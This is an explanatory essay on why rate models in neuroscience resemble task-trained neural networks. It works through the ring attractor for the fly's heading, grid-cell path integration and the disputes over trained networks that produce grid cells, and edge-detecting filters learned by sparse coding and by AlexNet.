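# Why neuroscience models resemble task-trained neural networks, and what this means for interpreting both

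## What rate models and trained networks have in common

Computational neuroscience builds mathematical models of nerve cells, or neurons, and the circuits they form. Several of its most successful models are very simple: they treat each neuron as a point without shape or inner chemistry, and represent the strength of each connection as a number. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and language models, also consist of simple units joined by numerical connection strengths. Engineers adjust these strengths until a network does some task well, usually without caring whether it resembles a brain. Yet neuroscientists who compare trained networks with brains often find similar activity, and in a few cases what looks like the same method of solving the problem. Why this happens is an open question, as is whether the methods researchers use to analyze artificial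 networks could also explain brains.

### Firing rates, tuning and weights

Neurons signal to one another mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second, so twenty spikes in half a second make a rate of 40. The rate leaves out the exact time of each spike. Experimenters often leave this out as well as modellers. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that experimenters usually analyse spikes averaged over time windows, several cells or repeated trials.

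Tuning is the way a neuron's activity depends on some variable. In the classic case, described in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. Many cells fired strongly to a narrow slit of light at one angle, and turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A plot of the firing rate against the angle is the cell's tuning curve.

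Population activity is the list of all the neurons' rates at one moment. For 256 neurons, it is 256 numbers, or equivalently a point in 256-dimensional space. The population's representation of an input or state is the pattern of activity that occurs with it.

A weight is a single number for the strength of a connection, positive if the sending neuron excites the receiving one and negative if it inhibits it. In the standard simplified description, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

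$$r_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the rate of neuron $i$, $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. A common choice for $\phi$ is rectification, $\phi(x)=\max(0,x)$, which keeps rates from going negative. Cao and Yamins regard this description as reasonably accurate for visual neurons under normal conditions, but provisional, because a better formula for the single neuron could replace it.

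### The rate equation

Real neurons take time to respond, and many circuits contain loops, so that a neuron's output comes back to it through others. A rate model therefore needs an equation for change over time. The usual one is

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W\phi(x) + Bu, \qquad y = C\phi(x)$$

The vector $x$ holds each neuron's summed input, and $\phi(x)$ holds the firing rates. $W$ contains the weights between neurons, $B$ carries an outside input $u$ into the network, and $C$ reads an output $y$ from the rates. The term $-x$ makes activity decay when nothing drives it, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how fast. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses $\tau = 100$ milliseconds, a value meant to reflect slow synapses that use NMDA receptors.

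A computer has to solve this equation in steps. Replace $dx/dt$ by the change over one step, $(x_t - x_{t-1})/\Delta t$, and rearrange:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \alpha\big(W\phi(x_{t-1}) + Bu_t\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}$$

With a step of 10 milliseconds and $\tau = 100$ milliseconds, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and so

$$x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + 0.1\big(W\phi(x_{t-1}) + Bu_t\big)$$

This is a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed back into one another. Each unit keeps nine tenths of its previous value and adds a tenth of the new input. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2016) notes that the usual machine-learning version is the case $\alpha = 1$, where none of the previous value is carried over and the update is $x_t = W\phi(x_{t-1}) + Bu_t$.

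The step size $\alpha$ does not change a network's fixed points, but it can change their stability. A fixed point is a state that no longer changes, and it satisfies $x = W\phi(x) + Bu$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) explains that a fixed point that is stable in the stepped network is also stable in the continuous one, but a fixed point that is stable in the continuous network can be unstable in the stepped one. For example, if a single active unit inhibits itself with weight −2 under a constant input, a small disturbance dies away in continuous time. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the disturbance shrinks to 70% of its size at each step, close to the 74% it would reach in continuous time over the same interval. At $\alpha = 1$, it doubles and changes sign at every step. Song and colleagues guard against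 this sort of artefact by using the largest step that still reproduces the behaviour of the continuous network.

The same equation covers networks without loops. If $W$ contains only connections from each layer of units to the next and the input is constant, the activity settles to exactly the values that a layered image-recognition network computes in one pass from input to output.

### Who sets the weights

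Both kinds of model use the same mathematics and differ mainly in how $W$ is set. In a traditional rate model, the modeller chooses the weights, guided by anatomy or by an idea of how the circuit works. The first attractor networks that modelled the sense of direction were built this way. In a task-trained network, an optimisation procedure sets the weights. The network in *Exploring neural manifolds* has 256 recurrent units, so $W$ has 65,536 entries, too many to set by hand without a strong theory of what they should be.

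The procedure is gradient descent. It starts from weights that are more or less random and runs the network on examples of the task, say two noisy signals of which the output should indicate the stronger. A formula called the loss scores how far the outputs fall from the correct ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the amount by which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the procedure moves each weight a small step the other way:

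$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Thousands of repetitions later the network may do the task well. The technique that computes all these derivatives efficiently, working backwards from the output, is backpropagation. For a recurrent network it also works backwards through the time steps. Few people take this for a description of how brains learn, and Song and colleagues say outright that their interest is in the result of learning and not in its mechanism.

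The loss specifies what the network should output, but not how the network should produce it. This makes a match with a brain interesting, but it also creates a difficulty, since networks with the same performance can differ substantially in their connections and dynamics, as Song and colleagues stress.

Rate networks can also be trained on recordings. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, each unit of a rate network reproduces the average response of one neuron recorded in the mouse's medial prefrontal cortex. This fitted model's resemblance to the recorded activity is expected, because the network was trained to match it.

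Hand-built and task-trained models usually leave out the same things:

- the timing of individual spikes;
- ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane whose opening and closing produce the spikes;
- dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs and which can combine them before they reach the cell body;
- the split between excitatory and inhibitory cells.

The last of these omissions is the easiest to reverse. Neurons in the mammalian cortex either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a regularity known as Dale's principle, whereas a unit in an ordinary artificial network may do both. Song and colleagues impose this rule by writing $W$ as a matrix of nonnegative numbers multiplied by a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones, which gives all of a unit's outgoing weights the same fixed sign and still allows training by gradient descent. *Disinhibitory signaling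 enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* does much the same with 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory units, and also trains each unit's time constant. The omissions are therefore a convention, and modellers can reverse some of them with little difficulty.

### Three kinds of resemblance

The claim that an artificial network is "like the brain" can mean at least three things. The network may have the same building blocks, such as point neurons, weights, and perhaps a similar layout of layers. It may have the same activity, so that its units or its whole population respond to inputs much as recorded neurons do. Or it may use the same algorithm, meaning that it performs the same steps on information in the same format.

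None of these guarantees the next. Two networks with identical building blocks can solve a task in different ways. Similar activity is stronger evidence that they solve it the same way, but it can mislead because a system may carry information that it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. A network could closely match the unused signals yet have nothing in common with the process behind the decision.

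Three levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 help to place these claims. For any information-processing system, the computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the steps and the format of the data, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. In clock arithmetic, for example, the problem might be to find the hour nine hours after five o'clock. One algorithm adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. Another treats each number as a rotation and combines the rotations, and some trained networks use waves and rotations of this kind for such arithmetic. Either algorithm could be carried out by neurons, by artificial units or on paper.

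In Marr's scheme, rate models and trained networks that share building blocks are similar at the level of implementation. A task-trained network and an animal doing the same laboratory task also match at the computational level, but only because an experimenter chose the task for both. Nobody specifies the algorithm by hand, so a match at the algorithmic level would be the real discovery. Researchers have to infer the algorithm from activity.

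### A shared ancestry

Rate models and trained networks have similar building blocks partly because artificial networks inherited theirs from neuroscience. Artificial networks got their name and their basic unit from an abstraction of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the early 1940s. Artificial networks for vision descend even more directly from neuroscience.

Of the 303 cells that Hubel and Wiesel classified, 233 were "simple" cells, for which both the angle and position of a slit of light mattered. The other 70 were "complex" cells, which also required the right angle but responded to a slit anywhere within a larger region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

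In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this suggestion into a working pattern recogniser. Its "S-cells" detect a local feature, and every S-cell in a given sheet applies the same weights at a different place in the image. Its "C-cells" pool over neighbouring S-cells, so a small shift of the pattern makes little difference. The network stacks several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers. Fukushima defined each cell's output as a nonnegative number proportional to the firing frequency of a biological neuron, which makes the neocognitron a rate model in the sense used here. It also had separate inhibitory cells, which later networks dropped. It learned without supervision, by strengthening the inputs of the cells that responded most. Because Fukushima gave the S-cells a weak preference for particular orientations before learning began, their orientation tuning does not independently confirm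 Hubel and Wiesel's findings.

Nine years later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) presented a network that read handwritten postcode digits. They described its alternating layers as reminiscent of the neocognitron. Because units in the same sheet share their weights, its 98,442 connections needed only 2,578 independent parameters. Backpropagation set all the weights from labelled examples, including those of the first layers, which the group had chosen by hand in earlier work. The system is a convolutional network, and networks of this kind still have the same basic design.

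It would therefore be circular to count the architecture's local feature detectors, pooling and hierarchy of layers as evidence that such networks work like the visual system. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, rightly concludes that validating the model means looking for matches that nobody engineered. Tuning that appears in freely trained weights can be such a match.

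### From brain models to interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal variables and the causal paths between them. The Transmitter's *Trading places* contrasts this with earlier interpretability work, which mostly related inputs to outputs, for instance to explain why a system refused one person a loan and not another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the targets of mechanistic work as features (properties of the input that the network represents), circuits (groups of connected parts that do a job together) and learned algorithms. Researchers may examine single units, rewrite the activity as a combination of learned features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, or switch parts off and watch what changes. Much of this would be familiar to a neuroscientist. For example, a linear probe is a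 simple classifier used to read a variable from a network's activity, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for brain scans.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that the connection between neuroscience models and task-trained networks goes beyond borrowed tools. They cite several successful simple models: a long-standing account of the cerebellum, reinforcement-learning models of the chemical messenger dopamine, attractor models of heading, and models in which sensory neurons encode their inputs efficiently. These models use only point neurons and synaptic weights, yet they account for the behaviour of single neurons. Task-trained networks have the same structure, so Whittington and Dorrell suggest that working out the brain's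 algorithms may parallel mechanistic interpretability.

The argument depends on a distinction between biological details that constrain the choice of algorithm and details that only support whichever algorithm is running. Whittington and Dorrell draw an analogy with a computer. The way a manufacturer treats the silicon is vital to the chip but doesn't limit which programs it can run, whereas finite memory does. They guess that ion channels, dendrites and spiking mostly support the algorithm, while a few other details, such as the fact that firing rates cannot be negative, constrain which algorithm is used. They name exceptions, among them neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes.

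These successes show that rate models can work well for some circuits, but the examples are selected, and Whittington and Dorrell observe that many of the best ones involve simple, well-defined algorithms. The data may also favour rate models if experimenters average spikes into rates before analysing them, because averaging removes most of the spike timing that the models lack. Cao and Yamins think such averages predict much of the behaviour studied in laboratories well, but add that this behaviour may differ significantly from complex behaviour in the wild.

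Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". To support it, researchers would have to know what a brain area computes and decipher the algorithm it uses. Most of the argument so far concerns the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Vision is harder because the algorithm is unknown, and often the task is too. Engineers chose to train networks to name the objects in photographs, but it isn't clear that the visual system evolved to solve the same problem.

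## Tracking heading and position with attractor networks

Navigation is an easier case than vision because researchers can state the problem exactly. An animal in complete darkness can still keep track of which way it faces, and roughly where it is, by adding up its own turns and steps. This is called path integration, and mathematically it is a running sum of velocity. In the 1990s, theorists worked out how a network of point neurons could compute this sum for heading, long before anyone could check a brain for the circuit. Other researchers later trained networks on the same kind of task, which lets us compare a hand-built model, a brain and a trained network.

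### A compass made of eight cells

The hand-built model of heading is the ring attractor. An attractor is a state, or a continuous set of states, to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. A network that tracks heading needs a continuous set because the animal can stop at any heading, and the activity must then stay constant.

Take eight cells with preferred headings 45 degrees apart: 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. It helps to picture them in a circle, although their place in the tissue makes no difference to the mathematics. Let the weight between two cells depend only on the angle between their preferred headings:

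$$W_{ij} = 0.5\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) - 0.25$$

Each cell then excites itself (0.25) and its two neighbours (0.10). It inhibits all the others, with weights of −0.25 for cells 90° away, −0.60 at 135° and −0.75 at 180°. Every cell also receives a constant drive of 12.1, and rates cannot go below zero.

Now suppose that the cells at 45°, 90° and 135° fire at 14.1, 20 and 14.1 spikes per second while the rest are silent. This is a bump of activity centred on 90°. For the bump to stay where it is, each cell's total input has to equal its current rate. The cell at 90° receives

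$$0.25 \times 20 \;+\; 2 \times 0.104 \times 14.1 \;+\; 12.1 \;\approx\; 20$$

which is what it needs. The same sum gives 14.1 for the cells at 45° and 135°, and zero or less for the other five. The bump therefore holds itself up: local excitation keeps its cells firing, and broad inhibition keeps the others quiet. If a stray burst makes the cell at 270° fire at 5 spikes per second, that cell's total input is about −19, and its activity dies away.

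The bump can also settle between cells. Rates of 7.1, 17.1, 17.1 and 7.1 in the cells at 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° form a steady state centred on 112.5°, and every heading in between has its own steady state. Having a steady state at every heading depends on accurate weights. If the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.45, the bump drifts to the nearest of the eight headings halfway between cells, and the network loses the true heading. With many more cells, the ring is smoother and such errors matter less.

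To move the bump around the ring, the model needs two more populations of eight cells, one for left turns and one for right turns. Each of these cells takes input from the heading cell with the same preferred heading, but excites the next heading cell in the direction of the turn. The right-turn cell for 90° excites the heading cell at 135°, and the left-turn cell for 90° excites the one at 45°. While the animal goes straight, both populations are equally active and their effects cancel.

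During a right turn, signals about the turn make the right-hand population more active. Suppose the imbalance adds a tenth of the bump, shifted by one cell, so that the heading cells at 90°, 135° and 180° gain 1.4, 2 and 1.4. The cell at 135° fires faster. The cell at 45° gains nothing, and growing inhibition from the far side reduces its rate, so the bump slides towards 135°. For small imbalances, doubling the imbalance doubles the bump's speed. When the turn ends, the pushes cancel again and the bump stays where it is, so its position is the sum of all the turns so far. The turning cells are called conjunctive because their firing depends on both heading and movement.

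### Overwriting a fly's sense of direction

The best evidence that an animal has such a circuit comes from the fruit fly. Its "compass neurons" send their fibres into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the brain's central complex. As *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* explains, a single bump of activity there follows the fly's turns, even in darkness, and persists when the fly stops moving. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other signs of a ring attractor found in earlier recordings, including that the bump locks onto one of two competing visual stimuli and only occasionally switches to the other.

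A bump that merely reflects a heading computed elsewhere could show much of this too, so Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) interfered with the bump in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*. They imaged the compass neurons of head-fixed flying flies and used light to activate chosen neurons (optogenetics), creating an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the circuit then maintained the artificial one. A ring of cells that excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole ring should behave this way, and Kim and colleagues did find local excitation and global inhibition. Vivek Jayaraman, the senior researcher, called this the "clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

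The mechanism that moves the bump was harder to establish. Turner-Evans (2017) notes that researchers had long modelled how turning signals could update a compass in darkness, but with limited experimental support. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* shows how the fly's anatomy could move the bump, using separate clockwise and anticlockwise neurons around a ring of 16 cells. The model's bump is 82.7° wide, compared with 82.3° in the fly, but the modellers chose the spread of excitation to produce this match, so it does not test the model.

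*The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) models the circuits of the fruit fly and the desert locust, which have different connections. Both models worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to changes of heading and the locust's tolerated more noise. Circuits with different wiring can therefore implement the same algorithm.

Mammals have heading cells with similar bell-shaped tuning curves, and the cells' combined activity also moves around a one-dimensional ring. But according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between these cells.

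### From a ring to a sheet

Position is harder to track than heading because it has two dimensions and no natural limit. In 2005 researchers recording from the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, found cells, now called grid cells, that each fire at many places in a room. These places form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor, usually called hexagonal because each place has six equally distant neighbours.

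In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) produced this pattern by extending the ring attractor to a sheet of neurons. Each neuron receives inhibition from a ring of surrounding neurons, and the whole sheet receives a steady excitatory drive. If the inhibition is strong enough, activity breaks up into evenly spaced blobs in a triangular pattern. Like the bump on the ring, the pattern can rest anywhere on the sheet.

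To make the pattern move, Burak and Fiete gave each neuron a preferred direction of movement. A neuron labelled "north" receives a signal that grows with running speed when the rat heads north, and its outgoing connections are centred a few neurons to its north. When the rat runs north, these neurons drive the sheet more strongly than the others, and the whole pattern moves north. A single neuron, which is what an electrode records, fires whenever a blob passes over it. Because the pattern moves in proportion to the rat's movement, the neuron fires at a lattice of places on the floor.

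This works only if the sum is accurate. If the pattern slipped by half a grid spacing, the neuron would fire between its usual places, and after enough slips the map would show no lattice. Burak and Fiete drove a simulated sheet of 128 by 128 neurons with a rat's recorded movements. The error stayed below 15 centimetres over about 260 metres and 20 minutes, while the grid spacing was about 48 centimetres. With plausible noise and network sizes, they estimated that the network could track position accurately for roughly 10 to 100 metres.

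In this version, neurons at one edge of the sheet connect to neurons at the opposite edge, which turns the sheet into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A sheet with free edges can also work, but it needs more careful tuning because the outside drive has to fade gradually towards the edges. In one network where it faded too sharply, the pattern rotated, and it stuck in place whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 centimetres per second.

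### Sixty positions from twelve cells

Because a grid repeats, a single sheet cannot distinguish places that are a whole grid spacing apart. Brains appear to solve this problem by using several grids. A rodent's grid cells form a handful of groups called modules. All the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own lattice.

A small example on a line shows how much this helps. Take three modules with periods of 3, 4 and 5 steps, and give each module one cell for every position within its period. That makes 12 cells, of which three are active at any time. Number each module's cells from zero:

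| Position | Active cell, period 3 | Active cell, period 4 | Active cell, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 47 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The combination repeats only after 60 steps, since 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. Twelve cells that each marked a single position would cover only 12 positions. The hippocampus has such cells, called place cells.

A code that used every on-off pattern of 12 cells could represent even more positions, 4,096 in total. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in their review of grid-cell theory, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, that such a code is hard to update after the animal takes a step. If the patterns were arbitrary, the circuit would have to learn a separate rule for each one. In a grid module, the active cell and the animal's movement determine the next active cell, wherever the animal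 is. Each module updates independently of the others.

The drawback is that a small error in one module can cause a large error in the estimated position. If the module with period 3 moves one step too far while the others are correct, the combination corresponds to a position 20 steps from the true one. Each module therefore has to sum movements accurately.

### Training networks to find their own way

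Hand-built models show how a circuit could produce grid cells, but their designers put in the shifted connections to make the pattern move. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* argues that such models do not explain why grid cells exist. One way to approach that question is to specify only the task and see what training produces.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The network followed the rate equation given earlier, with steps of a tenth of the time constant. The loss combined the error in position with penalties for large input and output weights and for high activity. The activity penalty stood in for the energy that firing uses, and no term in the loss rewarded grid-like activity.

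Some units nevertheless became active at places regularly spaced in a grid pattern. Others responded along parallel bands or near one wall, and the activity of many units varied with speed or direction. Experimenters have reported cells of all these types in the entorhinal cortex. The wall responses appeared earlier in training than the grid responses, much as border cells appear in rats at about two weeks of age and mature grid cells at about four.

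The grids were a poorer match. Their pattern repeated only a few times, and in a square arena they were usually rectangular, whereas rats' grid cells tend to form triangular grids even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggest that experience could explain the difference, since laboratory rats have usually been in spaces of other shapes, and that rats raised in a single square enclosure might develop square grids. Dorrell and Whittington instead point to two modelling choices: the units could take negative values, which firing rates cannot, and the network had to output coordinates rather than place cell activity.

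Also in 2018, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a much larger network, an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. The units were in a layer without loops, and the researchers randomly switched off many of that layer's units during training (dropout). Dorrell and Whittington call the units only "somewhat griddy" and cite Sorscher and colleagues' concern that smoothed random noise scores about as well on measures of grid-likeness. Neither network gives strong evidence that path integration alone leads to hexagonal grids.

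Sorscher and colleagues came much closer. In work that culminated in a 2023 paper, they trained an ordinary recurrent network to produce the activity of simulated place cells from velocity inputs. The network developed a module of hexagonal grid cells whose lattices all had the same orientation, and another group later got a similar result. The resemblance was close enough to prompt a debate, which centered on the simulated place cells.

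### The quarrel over the targets

A natural model of a place cell is a Gaussian, with activity that is highest at one spot and falls off smoothly around it. Sorscher and colleagues used a difference of Gaussians, a narrow Gaussian minus a broader one, which leaves a peak surrounded by a shallow trough.

The trough has a large effect. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a Gaussian the longest waves are the strongest, and strength declines smoothly as the waves get shorter. Subtracting a second Gaussian that is twice as wide, with the same total volume, gives a wave of frequency $k$ the strength

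$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the narrow hill. This is zero for the longest waves ($k=0$) and largest near $k = 0.96/\sigma$, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5 times $\sigma$. For a hill 12 centimetres wide, the strongest wave is about 78 centimetres long. A network that has to reproduce many such targets from a weighted sum of its units does best to devote those units to waves of about this length. If activity also cannot be negative, the best combination consists of waves in three directions, 60 degrees apart, whose crests meet on a triangular lattice. Both the pattern and its scale thus depend on targets that the modeller chose.

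Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete criticized the result on these grounds. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded twice more. Dorrell and Whittington, who have a competing grid-cell model, distinguish two criticisms. The first is that grids appear only when the modeller finely tunes the parameters. They do not think this is fatal, since a brain could use those parameters. They are more worried by the second, which is that recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, and many targets that are more realistic produce no grids in this framework. Grid cells and place cells may still be related in the way the model requires, but there is currently no evidence that they are.

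I find it more useful to ask which property of the grids comes from which ingredient.

A simpler calculation on the same targets, without path integration, already produces hexagonal grids. However, these grids fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, a split that experimenters do not see in animals. When the network must also path-integrate, the grids align. In these models, the hexagons therefore come from the targets and their alignment from the path-integration task, so each side is partly right.

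Hexagons can also appear without a difference of Gaussians. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, used plain Gaussian targets but rescaled the velocity input so that a small step of a given length always changes the activity by the same amount, whatever its direction:

$$\|v(x+\Delta x) - v(x)\| \approx s\,\|\Delta x\|$$

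Here $v(x)$ is the population's activity at position $x$ and $s$ is a constant. This property is useful in practice because it makes noise in the neurons produce equally large position errors in every direction, as Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*. The modeller still adds it to the task as an extra condition, and both groups also divided their networks into modules in advance.

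Even this condition may not be enough. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, argue that path integration with bounded firing rates requires a module's activity to lie on a torus. They built a network with this constraint and trained it to preserve small distances. Hexagonal firing appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. The firing fields were diffuse on a small torus and looked square on a large one. The task may therefore determine the overall shape of the population's activity much more firmly than it determines the tuning of single cells.

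### Four facts to explain

Dorrell and Whittington judge theories of grid cells by four facts: hexagonal tuning, shifted copies of one lattice within each module, several modules with different lattices, and conjunctive cells that respond to both grid position and heading. Their assessment of the main kinds of model comes out roughly as follows:

| Kind of model | Hexagonal tuning | Shifted copies | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
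|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built attractor network | Yes | Yes | In later versions | Yes |
| Efficient code for position, without path integration | In some versions | No | Not reliably | No |
| Standard recurrent network trained to path-integrate | With suitable targets or constraints | Yes | No | No |
| Path integration with weights that depend on the movement | Yes | Yes | With a suitable loss | No |

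The designers of attractor networks built in much of what the table's first row lists as the networks' features, whereas the modelers behind the other three rows started from an objective and worked out which code serves it best.

Shifted copies of the same lattice are the strongest evidence for path integration. They are an inefficient way to store position alone, because if one cell in a module cannot distinguish two places, no other cell in that module can either. Rotating or rescaling some of the lattices would usually make the code more informative, but it would also destroy the simple rule for updating it. The need to path-integrate would therefore explain the inefficiency. This argument assumes that neurons are scarce. Dorrell and Whittington find that with enough neurons, plain place cells are best whether or not the code has to path-integrate.

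Several modules appear only if the loss stops rewarding the network for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. With a loss that keeps rewarding this, a single module wins. Dorrell and Whittington's own earlier model uses a term of the form

$$e^{-\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the activity at position $x$. The term is close to zero once two places have clearly different activity, so any further improvement has to come from places that are still confusable. They know of only two models in which several modules of shifted copies emerge as the best solution. Theirs is one, and the other, by Schaeffer and colleagues, uses the same term.

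Both of these models use a different set of weights for each movement. Velocity acts through the changing weights, so no cells need to combine position with direction, and the models cannot explain conjunctive cells. Standard recurrent networks receive velocity as an ordinary input, so they could in principle develop such cells. So far, no one has reported a trained model that uses conjunctive grid cells to path-integrate.

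### How the pattern moves in rats and in trained networks

This gap matters because conjunctive cells perform the sum in the hand-built model, and recent recordings suggest that the rat's brain contains the wiring the model predicts. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded hundreds of cells at once in each of 16 rats. They looked for pairs in which one cell consistently fired within a few milliseconds of the other, a sign that the first connects to the second. Of 49,091 possible pairs from a conjunctive cell to an ordinary grid cell, 188 passed this test.

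Vollan and colleagues compared the two cells' lattices in 85 of these pairs, from 12 rats. The receiving cell's lattice was displaced by about a quarter of the grid spacing on average, and the displacement tended to follow the conjunctive cell's preferred direction (a correlation of 0.62). Unconnected pairs looked quite different. The agreement is loose for individual pairs, whose directions differed with a standard deviation of 55 degrees, and spike timing is only indirect evidence of a connection. Even so, the results broadly match a specific prediction about wiring, and such a match is less likely to arise by chance than a resemblance in tuning.

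The location of the conjunctive cells is less settled. Dorrell and Whittington place them in layer III of the entorhinal cortex. The cells belong to a group of directional cells that fire in time with the theta rhythm, and Vollan and colleagues found most of this group in the neighbouring parasubiculum.

The wiring may do more than update the rat's position. In many cycles of theta, a rhythm of about eight cycles per second, the position encoded by the grid cells swept outwards from the rat, alternately to the left and right of its head direction. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* reproduces these sweeps with a continuous attractor in which conjunctive cells provide the shifted input. The model also needs the theta rhythm and neurons whose response weakens as they keep firing.

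Standard trained networks solve the problem differently. Dorrell and Whittington review work by two groups who found that units with band-like tuning do the path integration in these networks, and that the networks can still track position without their grid cells. Mice, by contrast, were worse at path integration after a genetic change that disrupted their grid cells but spared other spatial cells.

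Chu and colleagues (2025) examined the units inside such networks and explained the difference. The network tracks movement across the floor along two directions separately. For each direction, a population of units forms a ring attractor and adds up movement along that direction only, so its units respond in bands across the floor. The network then builds grid cells from these bands because the training targets reward hexagonal patterns. Training thus produced ring attractors, but the network uses two of them, whereas the hand-built model and, apparently, the rat move a single two-dimensional pattern.

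This complicates a claim in the article on biological detail discussed earlier, where Whittington and Dorrell write that networks trained to path-integrate learn the same attractor networks that researchers have found in the fly and in the mammalian entorhinal cortex. In their review of grid cells, however, they conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms". The review's more detailed evidence favours this conclusion for position in two dimensions. A network can have hexagonal tuning, and even a whole module of properly aligned grid cells, while a different set of units does the path integration.

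## Edge detection, reward prediction and memory

Single units in trained networks closely match edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, but networks with very different objectives develop the same tuning. As with grid cells, the match is therefore weak evidence about what the cortex computes.

### Edges from photographs

Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells respond to a slit or edge at one angle in one place. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered a reason for this in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*. They supposed that the visual cortex describes each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns from a fixed set, and uses only a few of these patterns at a time. This is sparse coding. In a simple form, the objective is to minimise

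$$E = \Big\|I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

where $I$ is the patch, $\phi_i$ is one of the patterns and $a_i$ is the amount of it in the sum. The first term measures how badly the sum reconstructs the patch. The second is a charge on activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Training alternates between finding the best amounts for each patch and adjusting the patterns slightly to lower $E$.

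Suppose each image contains one of two edges, A or B, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With one pattern per edge, describing edge A takes amounts 1 and 0, a total activity of 1. The mixtures $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$ also reconstruct both edges exactly, but edge A now takes 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41. The penalty on total activity therefore favours a separate pattern for each edge. If A and B always appeared together at equal strength, the mixtures would have the lower total activity, 1.41 against 2, so which patterns the penalty favours depends on the images.

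Olshausen and Field trained their model on patches of natural scenes, using an objective that had no term for edges. Most of the patterns the model learned were small patches of light and dark stripes, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

Similar stripes appear in networks that learn to name objects. The usual example is AlexNet, a convolutional network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained in 2012 on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call the appearance of such filters in its early layers an especially striking result. Many of the filters are close to Gabor functions, waves that fade out away from a centre:

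$$e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(kx)$$

Some of the network's units respond to patches of colour. Unlike Fukushima, the network's designers gave its units no initial preference for any orientation. Training rewarded only correct labels and did not require the network to reconstruct the image or keep its first layer sparse.

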